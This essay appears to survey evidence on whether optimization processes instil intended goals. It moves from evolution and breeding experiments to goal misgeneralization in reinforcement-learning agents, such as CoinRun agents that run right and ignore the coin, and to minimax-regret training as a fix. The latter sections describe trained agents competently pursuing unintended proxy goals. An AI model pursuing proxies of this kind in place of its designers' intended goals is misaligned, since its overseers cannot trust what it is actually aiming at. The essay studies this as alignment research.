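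A trait's differential can even have the opposite sign from direct selection on that trait. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2001) presents data on 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the original group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Yet the gradient for thorax size was strongly positive, at 0.58, meaning that among bugs with the same other measurements, those with larger thoraxes survived better. The differential was negative because bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings, which were a serious disadvantage.

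The figures on men's status in 33 societies are closer to selection differentials than to selection gradients, and they include no scores for ambition itself. Adding those scores would help only to a point. In *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987) warn that unmeasured influences on fitness and very closely correlated traits can seriously complicate conclusions about selection. Scheiner, Donohue and colleagues point out that the environment can also mislead. If well-fed people are both more ambitious and more fertile, ambition will correlate with the number of children even if ambition has no effect on that number.

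Mitchell-Olds and Shaw recommend experiments in which researchers change a trait and measure the effect on fitness. Such experiments are practical for some traits of plants and small animals but impossible for the ambitions of people who lived fifty thousand years ago.

### Comparing species

When biologists can't run experiments, they can use comparisons between species as natural experiments. Suppose species A is closely related to B but lives the way C does. If some trait of A is more like C's than B's, the shared way of life explains it better than ancestry does, probably through selection. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of primates in which males are larger than females. Biologists had two explanations, that males compete for mates or that the sexes use different resources. A comparison across species supported the first.

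However, related species are not independent evidence. If twelve species inherited a trait from one ancestor, the trait evolved once, and whatever else that ancestor passed on will seem linked to it in all twelve. Biologists therefore use family trees to estimate how many times a trait evolved and whether it arose after the condition that supposedly favoured it.

Evidence from people alone is limited because the eight billion people who care about status may have inherited that concern from the same few ancestors. A better test would be whether a similar concern arose repeatedly in animals whose rank affects their breeding, and is missing in their solitary relatives. This test would also need a definition of wanting status that applies to other animals, such as baboons.

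### Mice bred to run

Breeding experiments remove much of this uncertainty, because the breeder writes down the target beforehand and can keep unselected animals for comparison. In one of the longest breeding experiments, the biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues bred mice for running on a wheel. They set up eight separate lines of ordinary laboratory mice, with ten families in each. Every generation, they gave young mice a wheel for six days and counted the turns on the fifth and sixth. In four lines, they bred the next generation from the top runners in each family, while in the other four they picked parents without regard to running.

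They used several lines of each type because small closed populations change by chance. If one selected line became fatter than one control line, the difference might be due to chance. If all four selected lines differ from all four controls in the same way, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Swallow, Carter and Garland reported in 1998 that after ten generations the selected lines ran 75% further per day than the controls, mainly by running faster rather than for longer. By generation 43 they ran 2.85 times as far as the controls. Progress had stopped well before then, although the researchers kept choosing the best runners.

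A mouse might run further because it wants to or because its body makes running easier, and selecting for high wheel counts favors either. Several later experiments suggest that the selected mice became more motivated to run. In 2001 Rhodes and colleagues gave the mice cocaine and another drug that prolongs the action of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation. The drugs reduced running in the selected mice but had little effect on the controls, which would be hard to explain if the two groups differed only in their muscles and lungs.

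Belke and Garland (2007) made mice press a lever to earn time on a wheel. When each reward was 90 seconds of running, nearly all the control mice earned the full 20 rewards in a session but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, few of the selected mice did. When each reward was half an hour, nearly all the mice of both kinds did. Breeding for a high daily total seems to have made short runs less rewarding. "These mice love running" is therefore a poor description of the goal that selection produced, although it fits everything they do in their home cages.

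The mice also changed in ways the researchers had not aimed for. The selected lines became smaller and leaner, and had higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone. In two of the four selected lines, a rare gene variant that halves the mass of the hind-leg muscles became common. Garland and colleagues concluded in 2002 that the selection regime had favoured this variant. If so, small muscles were not a byproduct, even though the researchers never examined the mice's legs when choosing which to breed. The variant contributed to the mice's success by helping them turn the wheel. It was not necessary, though, since the other two lines came to run about as far without it, which shows that a breeder's target does not determine how animals will reach it.

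### Foxes bred to be tame

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes only for friendliness to people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment and continued it after his death. The researchers tested each pup by offering it food while trying to stroke it, and let only a small minority, the friendliest, breed. They kept the foxes' contact with people brief so that training could not make them tame. In 1999 Trut reported that the friendliest class, pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, had grown from 18% of pups in the tenth generation to 70–80%.

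The foxes became famous mainly for changes the researchers had not selected for. Some had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, like dogs. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had altered the hormones that control development, and that this caused the other changes. On this account, dogs, pigs and cattle share such features because people chose tame animals, and the features came as byproducts.

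Trut's figures support this idea unevenly. About 12% of the tame foxes had white patches on the head, compared with 0.7% of other farm foxes, and about 9% had tails curled into a circle, compared with 0.8% of the others. Floppy ears, perhaps the best-known change, were rare in both groups, at 0.23% of the tame foxes and 0.17% of the others.

In 2019 Kathryn Lord and co-authors published a criticism based on the foxes' history. Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms rather than the wild, and their ancestors had lived in captivity in eastern Canada, where farmers on Prince Edward Island had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs and records show friendly foxes and foxes with white patches decades before the experiment. If the founders already carried the variants for such traits, the traits could have become more common by chance or inbreeding in a population that began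 with 130 animals. Lord and her co-authors also complained that reports of the experiment seldom gave the information needed to connect these traits with tameness, such as when each one first appeared and whether the foxes that had it were the tame ones.

Trut and two colleagues disputed this in a reply, arguing that Belyaev's foxes were very different from the Canadian ones. Neither side doubts that selection made the foxes tamer. But Lord's criticism makes the rapid change less surprising, since some of it may have happened before 1959. It also weakens the case that the white patches and curled tails are byproducts of tameness.

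More lines would have helped here, as they did with the mice. The Russian researchers kept unselected foxes and later bred an aggressive line, but they had only one tame line. If they had bred four tame lines from separate founders, and white patches had spread in all four but in none of the unselected lines, chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only one tame line, the patches may have come with tameness or from the particular foxes that founded the line.

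## How much does it matter that the goal was named in advance?

The breeders of mice and foxes chose their targets before they began, whereas people who credit evolution with instilling a desire for status chose theirs after seeing what people want. Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter II* retells a fable that fits the second case, told by an eighteenth-century preacher, the Dubner Maggid. A man walking through a forest sees many trees with an arrow in the exact centre of a target. He meets a boy with a bow and asks how he always hits the centre. The boy explains that he shoots first and then draws the target.

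In the better-known version, a Texan fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around each hole and shows the neighbours how well he shoots. Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter* points out that the holes are far weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. They can still be some evidence, depending on how much of the barn he would have been willing to paint. If he would have painted targets only around holes near the barn door, a hole near the door is some evidence that he was aiming there and can shoot.

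### A model with twenty goals

Under the law of likelihood, which Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) states in order to attack it, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. On many accounts, the ratio of the two probabilities also measures how strong the support is. An observer with prior odds on the two hypotheses multiplies them by this ratio to get new odds, so people who start from different odds can agree on the ratio and still disagree about the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists reason only with the ratios and leave individuals to compute final probabilities if they want them.

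Suppose that a training process always produces an agent with exactly one of N = 20 coherent goals, and that somebody chose one of the 20 beforehand. A well-aimed process produces the chosen goal with probability h = 0.8 and otherwise lands on any of the other 19 equally often. An unaimed process lands on each of the 20 equally often. An observer then looks at the agent and announces a success or a failure. This observer may be lenient, and would announce a success for any of k goals, the chosen one among them. The likelihood ratio for a success is:

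[h + (1 − h)(k − 1)/(N − 1)] / (k/N)

The top line is the chance that a well-aimed process gets a success, either by hitting the chosen goal or by missing it and landing on one of the other goals that count. The bottom line is the chance that an unaimed process gets one. If the observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the process is well aimed, which is a probability of 20%, a success changes that probability as follows:

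| Goals that would count (k) | Chance of success if well aimed | Chance of success if unaimed | Ratio | Probability of good aim after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

An observer who would have counted any goal as a success learns nothing from the goal they see. Even a slightly vague word weakens the evidence considerably. If "status" covers three of the twenty goals (being admired, being feared and being famous), the ratio drops from 16 to 5.5.

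A failure, unlike a success, changes the odds by the same factor for every value of k below 20. Any one of the goals that nobody chose has a probability of about 1% under a well-aimed process and 5% under an unaimed one. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the process was well aimed by about 0.21, taking them from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 19. A lenient observer reports fewer failures, but each is equally strong evidence.

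The numbers are invented and the model is much simplified. Real agents may have several goals or none. Nobody knows how to count goals, and dividing them more finely gives a larger N. A real process is better at instilling some goals than others, so a single h is unrealistic. An unaimed process also probably wouldn't produce every goal equally often. If it produced the chosen goal half the time, even the strictest observer's ratio would be only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so seeing that goal in the agent would be weak evidence of successful training even if it had been named in advance.

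In practice k is hard to determine, because it depends on what the observer would have said about agents that never existed. Eli Tyre wrote about status, but if people had been obsessed with tidiness instead, somebody might have written the same essay about tidiness. If so, k is large, even though the essay names only one goal.

### The trick deck

An observer might try to get around this by making the hypothesis more specific. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) discusses an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which somebody turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. That card was certain to appear if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and had a 1 in 52 chance if the deck is normal, so the law of likelihood favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have equally favoured a deck made up entirely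 of that card. Some people find this disturbing, but Royall does not.

By the same reasoning, the fact that people want status favors "the process was aimed at status" over "the process was unaimed" by a factor of 16. If people had wanted tidiness, that fact would have favored "the process was aimed at tidiness" over "the process was unaimed" by the same factor.

The factor is correct, but it multiplies a much smaller number than people tend to assume. An observer who doesn't know what a well-aimed process would have been aimed at has to divide the initial 20% among twenty possible targets, at 1% each. When the agent turns out to pursue status, the probability that the process was aimed at status rises from 1% to 16%, and the probability that it was aimed at something else falls from 19% to 4%. The total is still 20%, so the observation doesn't make it more likely that the process was well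 aimed. Similarly, an arrow in a tree makes it more likely that the boy was aiming at that tree, if he was aiming at all, but no more likely that he can aim.

### Does the date matter?

None of these calculations takes into account when the goal was named. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such timing should matter. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025), a hypothesis *accommodates* data if its inventor designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without such design. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better evidence in itself, while weak predictivism holds that prediction is a sign of something else that counts in a hypothesis's favour.

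The economist John Maynard Keynes thought "the peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation" was "altogether imaginary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some earlier reason for it, and Keynes held that this reason provides the extra support, so a mere guess gains none from being made first.

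Patrick Maher's thought experiment seems to show otherwise. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another predicted all 100 tosses beforehand, got the first 99 right, and also predicted heads for the last. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more. Maher's explanation is that this person probably has a reliable method, since a guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. In terms of the model, the second person could have succeeded with only one sequence, while the first would have recited whatever came up.

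Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Anyone can see that pattern, so there is little reason to trust one person more than the other about the hundredth toss. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that even Maher's account shows no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

A training example supports the same conclusion. A trainer seals the chosen goal in an envelope. An observer watches the finished agent for a month, writes down the goal that best predicts its behaviour, and only then opens the envelope. A match still has the full ratio of 16, even though the observer learned the target last, because nobody could have changed the sealed goal to suit the agent. Another trainer announces in January that the agent will want "something worthwhile". That target is so vague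 that it is almost useless, even though it was named early.

The targeting claim requires somebody to choose a goal before training starts, since otherwise training has no target. But an observer can learn about that choice at any time.

Naming targets early helps in practice because people are bad at judging how many possibilities they have considered. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and weaning, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found a number of high correlations. If a researcher checks 100 unrelated pairs against a one-in-twenty standard, about five will pass by chance, and a researcher who writes up those five may honestly forget the other 95. Mayo objects to building a hypothesis from the data when it would probably have fit even if it were false. She doesn't object when a teacher calculates a class's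 average score from the scores themselves, because that claim is certainly right even though it was built to fit.

Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers. Most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred evidence that a theory had predicted before anyone knew it, while the social scientists did not. Schindler defends the preference by arguing that nobody can tailor a theory to evidence that doesn't exist yet, whereas outsiders often can't tell which known facts a theorist used. This is a good argument for publishing a target early, and it is compatible with weak predictivism.

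Naming the goal early also has a drawback. Dellsén argues that people who have already announced a hypothesis have a motive to manipulate or invent data to fit it, whereas nobody could have faked data to fit a hypothesis that hadn't yet been proposed. Trainers have a milder form of this motive, since someone who has promised an honest agent has a reason to see honesty in ambiguous behaviour. The envelope guards against this too, as long as the observer isn't the trainer.

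### Targets that theory supplies

Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein published general relativity. Dellsén notes that philosophers often still count it as a prediction of the theory, because it seemingly played no role in the theory's construction. Similarly, everyone already knows what people want, but a target for evolution can be independent of that knowledge if someone could have arrived at the target without relying on it, as with the taste for sugar.

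Avoiding starvation also passes this test, but watching short videos on a phone does not, and dynomight says that counting it as a success would mean choosing the goal after seeing the result.

Status falls in between. A biologist who had never met a human could observe that high-ranking males in other primate species mate more often, and predict that humans would care about rank. This would be a real prediction, but it would leave out nearly everything that makes the human case impressive, such as scientists planning their careers around citations.

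Worrall's account of prediction helps show what is missing. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The theory's fit to those fringes is then not evidence for the theory, because the physicists used the fringes to calculate the wavelength. If the same wavelength then gives the right result in a different experiment, that result is evidence for the theory.

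A theory that people evolved to desire status has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify what brings status in each society. If an anthropologist fills the gap by watching what people strive for, she will find that people everywhere strive for status, whatever they strive for. If she instead records whom people defer to, works out what those individuals have in common, and only then checks whether everyone else strives for it, she could turn out to be wrong. The second method gives much better evidence, even if she arrives long after the desire evolved in both cases.

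Even when the target is named independently, the evidence supports less than a builder would like. The goals that evolutionary theory predicts are ones that helped foragers reproduce. If people have most of them, selection is good at instilling goals *of that kind*. This evidence doesn't cover goals that never helped anyone reproduce, which a builder might want an agent to have.

### From an accident to a deliberate attempt

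If Dynomight's argument is right, it matters much less that no target was chosen in advance. Evolution optimized for reproduction and happened to make people avoid rotting smells along the way. Dynomight suggests this is strong evidence that, if evolution had tried to make people avoid those smells, "it would have done at least as well". On this view, we learn little from failures, because a missing subgoal may have been unimportant.

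The argument supports the possibility claim. People avoid rotting smells, so an optimizer can produce creatures that avoid them. A breeder who selected directly for this trait would plausibly succeed.

But the argument starts from successes that somebody noticed, and these may be the goals that were easy to instil. Suppose that 5 of the 20 goals are easy and 15 are hard, and that a deliberate attempt instils an easy goal 95% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. Accidents will presumably produce mostly easy goals. Someone who studies only those accidents will correctly conclude that a deliberate attempt at the same goals would succeed about 95% of the time. However, a builder whose goal is equally likely to be any of the 20 will succeed only 27.5% of the time.

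Ignoring failures makes this worse. In the original model, a strict observer who starts at 20% confidence has a 20% chance of seeing a success and rising to 80%, and an 80% chance of seeing a failure and falling to 5%. The observer's average confidence afterwards is still 20%, as it should be. An observer who counts successes but ignores failures will become more confident on average, whatever the process is like. Dynomight is right that one missing subgoal is weak evidence, since selection may never have favoured it, but such evidence can add up if hundreds of conceivable goals are missing.

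An experiment with pictures shows a separate problem with the words "at least as well". Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small neural network, and a user looked at 15 images, picked favourites as parents and got a new generation of variants. After 74 generations, one line of images produced a convincing skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users had picked each for its own appeal.

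Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images that Picbreeder had already produced and made them targets. They used the same software but replaced the human users with a score for resemblance to the target. They ran 20 searches for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 images. The searches reached the simplest pattern 14 times, a crescent 11 times and an eye once, but never reached a warped pattern, a butterfly or the skull.

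Woolley and Stanley explain that a score for resemblance to a skull rejects the ancestors a skull needs, such as a doughnut, because they don't look like skulls. So an optimizer can fail to find a target that it once found by accident. The comparison is imperfect because human taste was part of the original process, and the resemblance score was a different training signal. Woolley and Stanley answer that a more accurate score would have done worse, since it would have penalized the doughnut more heavily. The skull was also one memorable image among thousands, and nobody knows how often breeding without a set goal would produce another.

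They concede that Picbreeder found the skull only once, and suggest crediting it instead with repeatedly producing interesting images. That seems a fair way to judge Picbreeder, but it is little help to someone who needs a skull.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) had more success with a different optimizer. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they used gradient descent to train a network to draw the same skull, and the copy looks identical. The training worked only after they had rearranged the original network's wiring into regular layers. The two networks are very different internally. In the bred network, changing a single connection can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained copy they found only meaningless distortions. Aiming for the same target can therefore succeed or fail depending on the optimizer, and a network that succeeds may differ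 internally from the one that first produced the image by accident.

### How many times did evolution try?

Suppose somebody had precisely named status as the goal before humans existed. That would still be one success in one attempt. A process that instils the chosen goal 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so by the usual statistical standard, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in a row would rule out rates below 74%, and ruling out rates below 95% would take 59.

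Billions of people with shared ancestors are not billions of attempts. The seven subgoals that dynomight scored aren't seven separate attempts either, because one lineage acquired them all under much the same conditions. If every pair among n results has the same correlation r, their average is as informative as this number of independent results:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the correlation r is 0.5, which is only a guess, seven subgoals provide as much evidence as 1.75 independent ones. Eight billion results with the same correlation would provide as much as 2.

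Other animals provide additional attempts at some goals, since hunger and fear are widespread and parents care for their young in many separate lineages. But humans are the only clear case of a species that plans for decades around an abstract idea. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* cites the absence of ruins, but that absence adds no attempts if no other species became able to build cities.

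More attempts at the same goal would only partly help. Woolley and Stanley ran 120 searches and succeeded in 26 of them, or 22%, but that average doesn't describe any of their six targets. If they had spent all 120 searches on the simplest pattern, they would probably have measured a success rate of around 70% and learned nothing about the other targets, such as the skull.

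## When does behaviour reveal which goal an agent learned?

Researchers can choose a game-playing agent's reward and retrain the agent repeatedly, which nobody can do with human evolution. They can then put the agent in a situation where the intended goal and a suspected proxy lead to different places. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used such situations to show that an agent trained on a correct reward can skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

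Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for touching a coin. A program generates the levels, and the agent trained on 100,000 of them, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

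*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training signal was correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so not every coin it collects is evidence that it wants coins. To estimate how often such accidents happen, the researchers worked out how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed visible coins a little less often than this baseline predicts. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, though much less than the end of the level did.

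Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and placing it at random more often reduced it further. In the other 98%, running right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from those levels which one its designers wanted.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
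| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it did not need |

In the cheese maze, the researchers also varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Heading for the exact corner no longer always worked, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep relying on a proxy even when the proxy sometimes fails in training.

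In the maze with coloured objects, the right choice depends on what the designer meant the yellow line to stand for. Choosing the gem is a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to find lines, but a success if the designer wanted it to find yellow things. The 89% figure excludes trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

In the game keys and chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen icons that show how many keys it is carrying. The agent first pursued keys because they helped it open chests, but like the human taste for sugar, the pursuit continued after it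 had stopped being useful.

### Does the agent have a goal at all?

Running to the right could be goal-directed or just a reflex. Langosco and colleagues count something as goal misgeneralization only if the behaviour is goal-directed. They borrow a test for this from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). In this test, a *device* is a rule that maps each input to an output, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* chooses actions because they serve a goal, perhaps with occasional errors.

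Anything can be described as pursuing a goal or as a mechanism, but one description usually predicts better or is much shorter. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case. One of AlphaGo's networks plays Go well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is still a far simpler description of it than a list of its parameters.

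Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with Bayes' rule. Let τ be the path that something takes. An observer averages the probability of τ over many possible goals R to get the agent account, and over many possible devices d to get the device account:

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(R) p(τ | R)

p(τ | device) = Σ p(d) p(τ | d)

If the observer starts with even odds that the thing is an agent, the probability that it is one after observing τ is p(τ | agent) / [p(τ | agent) + p(τ | not agent)].

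One experiment compared agent and device accounts of paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent account, the possible goals were the four balloons. In the device account, the possible devices reacted to the square ahead and their own last move. When the path led straight to the magenta balloon, the agent account made the path about 940 times as probable as the device account did. For 25 steps of running in circles, the device account made the path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent account did. Neither account explained a random walk well, but the device account was favoured with a probability of 92%.

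The result depends on which goals the observer includes. One path turned whenever it met a wall, and the test classified it as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that someone might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they had included, so the agent account could not use it to explain the path.

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to scripted paths on a similar grid. A path that led to the right place and one that led competently to the wrong place each had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route had a probability of about 7%. The test can separate goal misgeneralization from a loss of capability, but the observer needs the reward, or a comparison of particular goals, to tell a right goal from a wrong one. The researchers say the calculation soon becomes intractable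 in large environments, and they did not run the test on their trained CoinRun and maze agents. The evidence that those agents were goal-directed is that they kept navigating skilfully.

Their formal definition also requires the reward in the new situation to be "low", but they don't say how low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, a CoinRun agent that misses every coin does no harm, because nobody would have collected the coins without it either. Goal misgeneralization can therefore make an agent anything from useless to destructive, and in most of these experiments the agent is closer to useless than destructive.

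### Mazes that separate the cheese from the corner

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how rare the informative situations can be before training stops detecting a proxy (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). They call each possible situation a level, θ. Let V(π, θ) be the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal, and V′(π, θ) its average total reward under the proxy goal.

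- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V′ there also maximizes V. Pursuing the proxy as well as possible costs nothing.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that maximizes V′ there falls more than C short of the highest possible V.

Suppose the intended goal is for a mouse to find cheese, and the proxy goal is for it to go to the corner. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but some are not. For example, if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no policy can earn any reward for finding it, so the mouse loses no reward by going to the corner.

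*Expected regret* is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level:

G(π, θ) = max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99%. In the remaining 1% it can lose at most 1 per maze, so ignoring the cheese lowers its average return by at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Real training always stops a little short of the best possible average return. If it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of that average, it may produce a mouse that ignores cheese.

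The general theorem has the same logic. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β the larger share in deployment, and ε the shortfall that training tolerates. If α ≤ ε, then there is a policy π for which all of these are true:

V(π, training) ≥ max V(·, training) − ε

V′(π, deployment) = max V′(·, deployment)

V(π, deployment) < max V(·, deployment) − βC

Training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and does badly at the intended goal. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.9, this mouse falls more than 0.81 short, although it was at most 0.01 short in training. The theorem does not imply that training *will* produce such a policy, because that depends on which acceptable policies the optimizer tends to find.

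The same reasoning applies to an observer who has only the trained mouse to study. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner behave identically when the cheese is in the corner, so watching even a million of these mazes doesn't change the odds between the two goals. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere do change the odds, by an amount that depends on how often a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in small mazes stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to another one. At that rate, a mouse that reaches the cheese first in one such maze favours "wants cheese" by a factor of at most 1/0.2 = 5. Ten successes in ten independent mazes favour it by a factor of at most 5^10, or nearly ten million.

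Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how many distinguishing levels training needs. They built three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents generally pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the cheese-in-the-corner game and in a version of keys and chests. In the third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. They also checked that the low-scoring agents were still competent. Those agents did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

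These thresholds come from particular games and training lengths, so a builder can't assume that 10% will be enough elsewhere. Longer training slightly lowered the share needed in the game with the dish. In the CoinRun experiments, even 2% helped a great deal, but Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Training could also focus on the levels where the agent does badly. In *minimax expected regret*, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives the current policy the most regret, and training seeks the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can put the cheese far from the corner in every maze. The mouse's average regret then rises from at most 0.01 to nearly 1, so the mistake has a large effect on the training objective.

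Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the search comes close enough to its aim. Let Λ be any mixture of levels, and let ρ range over all policies. If

max over Λ of G(π, Λ) ≤ min over ρ of [max over Λ of G(ρ, Λ)] + ε

then

V(π, deployment) ≥ max V(·, deployment) − ε

So a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, however common distinguishing levels are there. When the policy can see the whole level, the minimum is zero, because a single policy can do the best thing in each level. The adversary only has to find levels where the agent could do better, which doesn't require identifying the proxy.

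An adversary that looked for low scores would be less useful than one that looks for high regret, because it could fill the training with mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. The mouse scores lowest in these mazes, but nothing it does there affects its score. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids them, because nobody could have done better in an unsolvable maze and so the regret is zero.

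Real adversaries only approximate this. One method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Another also randomly changes stored levels, for example by moving walls, and keeps the changed levels that look useful. The methods estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current score in a level from either its best score there so far or the true maximum, which a separate program calculated.

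In most cases the adversaries selected distinguishing levels far more often than chance, which prevented many of the failures. When 1% of the mazes separated the cheese from the corner, every adversarial method produced mice that went for the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The method that edited levels and used the true maximum was very robust in all three games, even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When no training levels were distinguishing, it needed edits that could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese.

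The results were worse when the method had to estimate the maximum score from past scores. In keys and chests, agents seldom got a high score by luck in the distinguishing levels, so their best past score was too low and the adversary underestimated their regret. The editing method did worse than ordinary training there. The researchers also tested mice in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions, and found that even some mice that usually found the cheese failed to find it in certain positions.

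*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and proposes one that does better. The researchers also changed how the adversary learns to build levels, and the two changes together helped most in large environments. Even with a perfect estimate, learning can stall, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes. Once the agent has reached the lowest achievable bound on its regret in every level, the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further. For example, if the mouse can't see the cheese in some mazes, it will make unavoidable mistakes there, and the adversary could keep returning to those mazes.

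### The proxies that nobody tested

When an agent passes a distinguishing test, an observer can rule out only the proxy goals that would have made it fail. A mouse that finds the cheese wherever it is placed probably isn't aiming for the corner, but it might be aiming for anything yellow. Minimax regret gives a broader guarantee because it limits the damage from every proxy, including ones nobody has thought of. But the guarantee covers only levels the adversary can build. If none of those levels contains a yellow object other than cheese, the guarantee doesn't cover environments that do.

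The CoinRun agent's proxy was also ambiguous, because it could have been either running to the right or running to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues separated these by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall. But the network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin, and the agent's behaviour alone would not have revealed the critic's proxy.

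Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a stranger proxy behind the apparent preference for colour. Shrinking the game's images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents, usually changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training mazes. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

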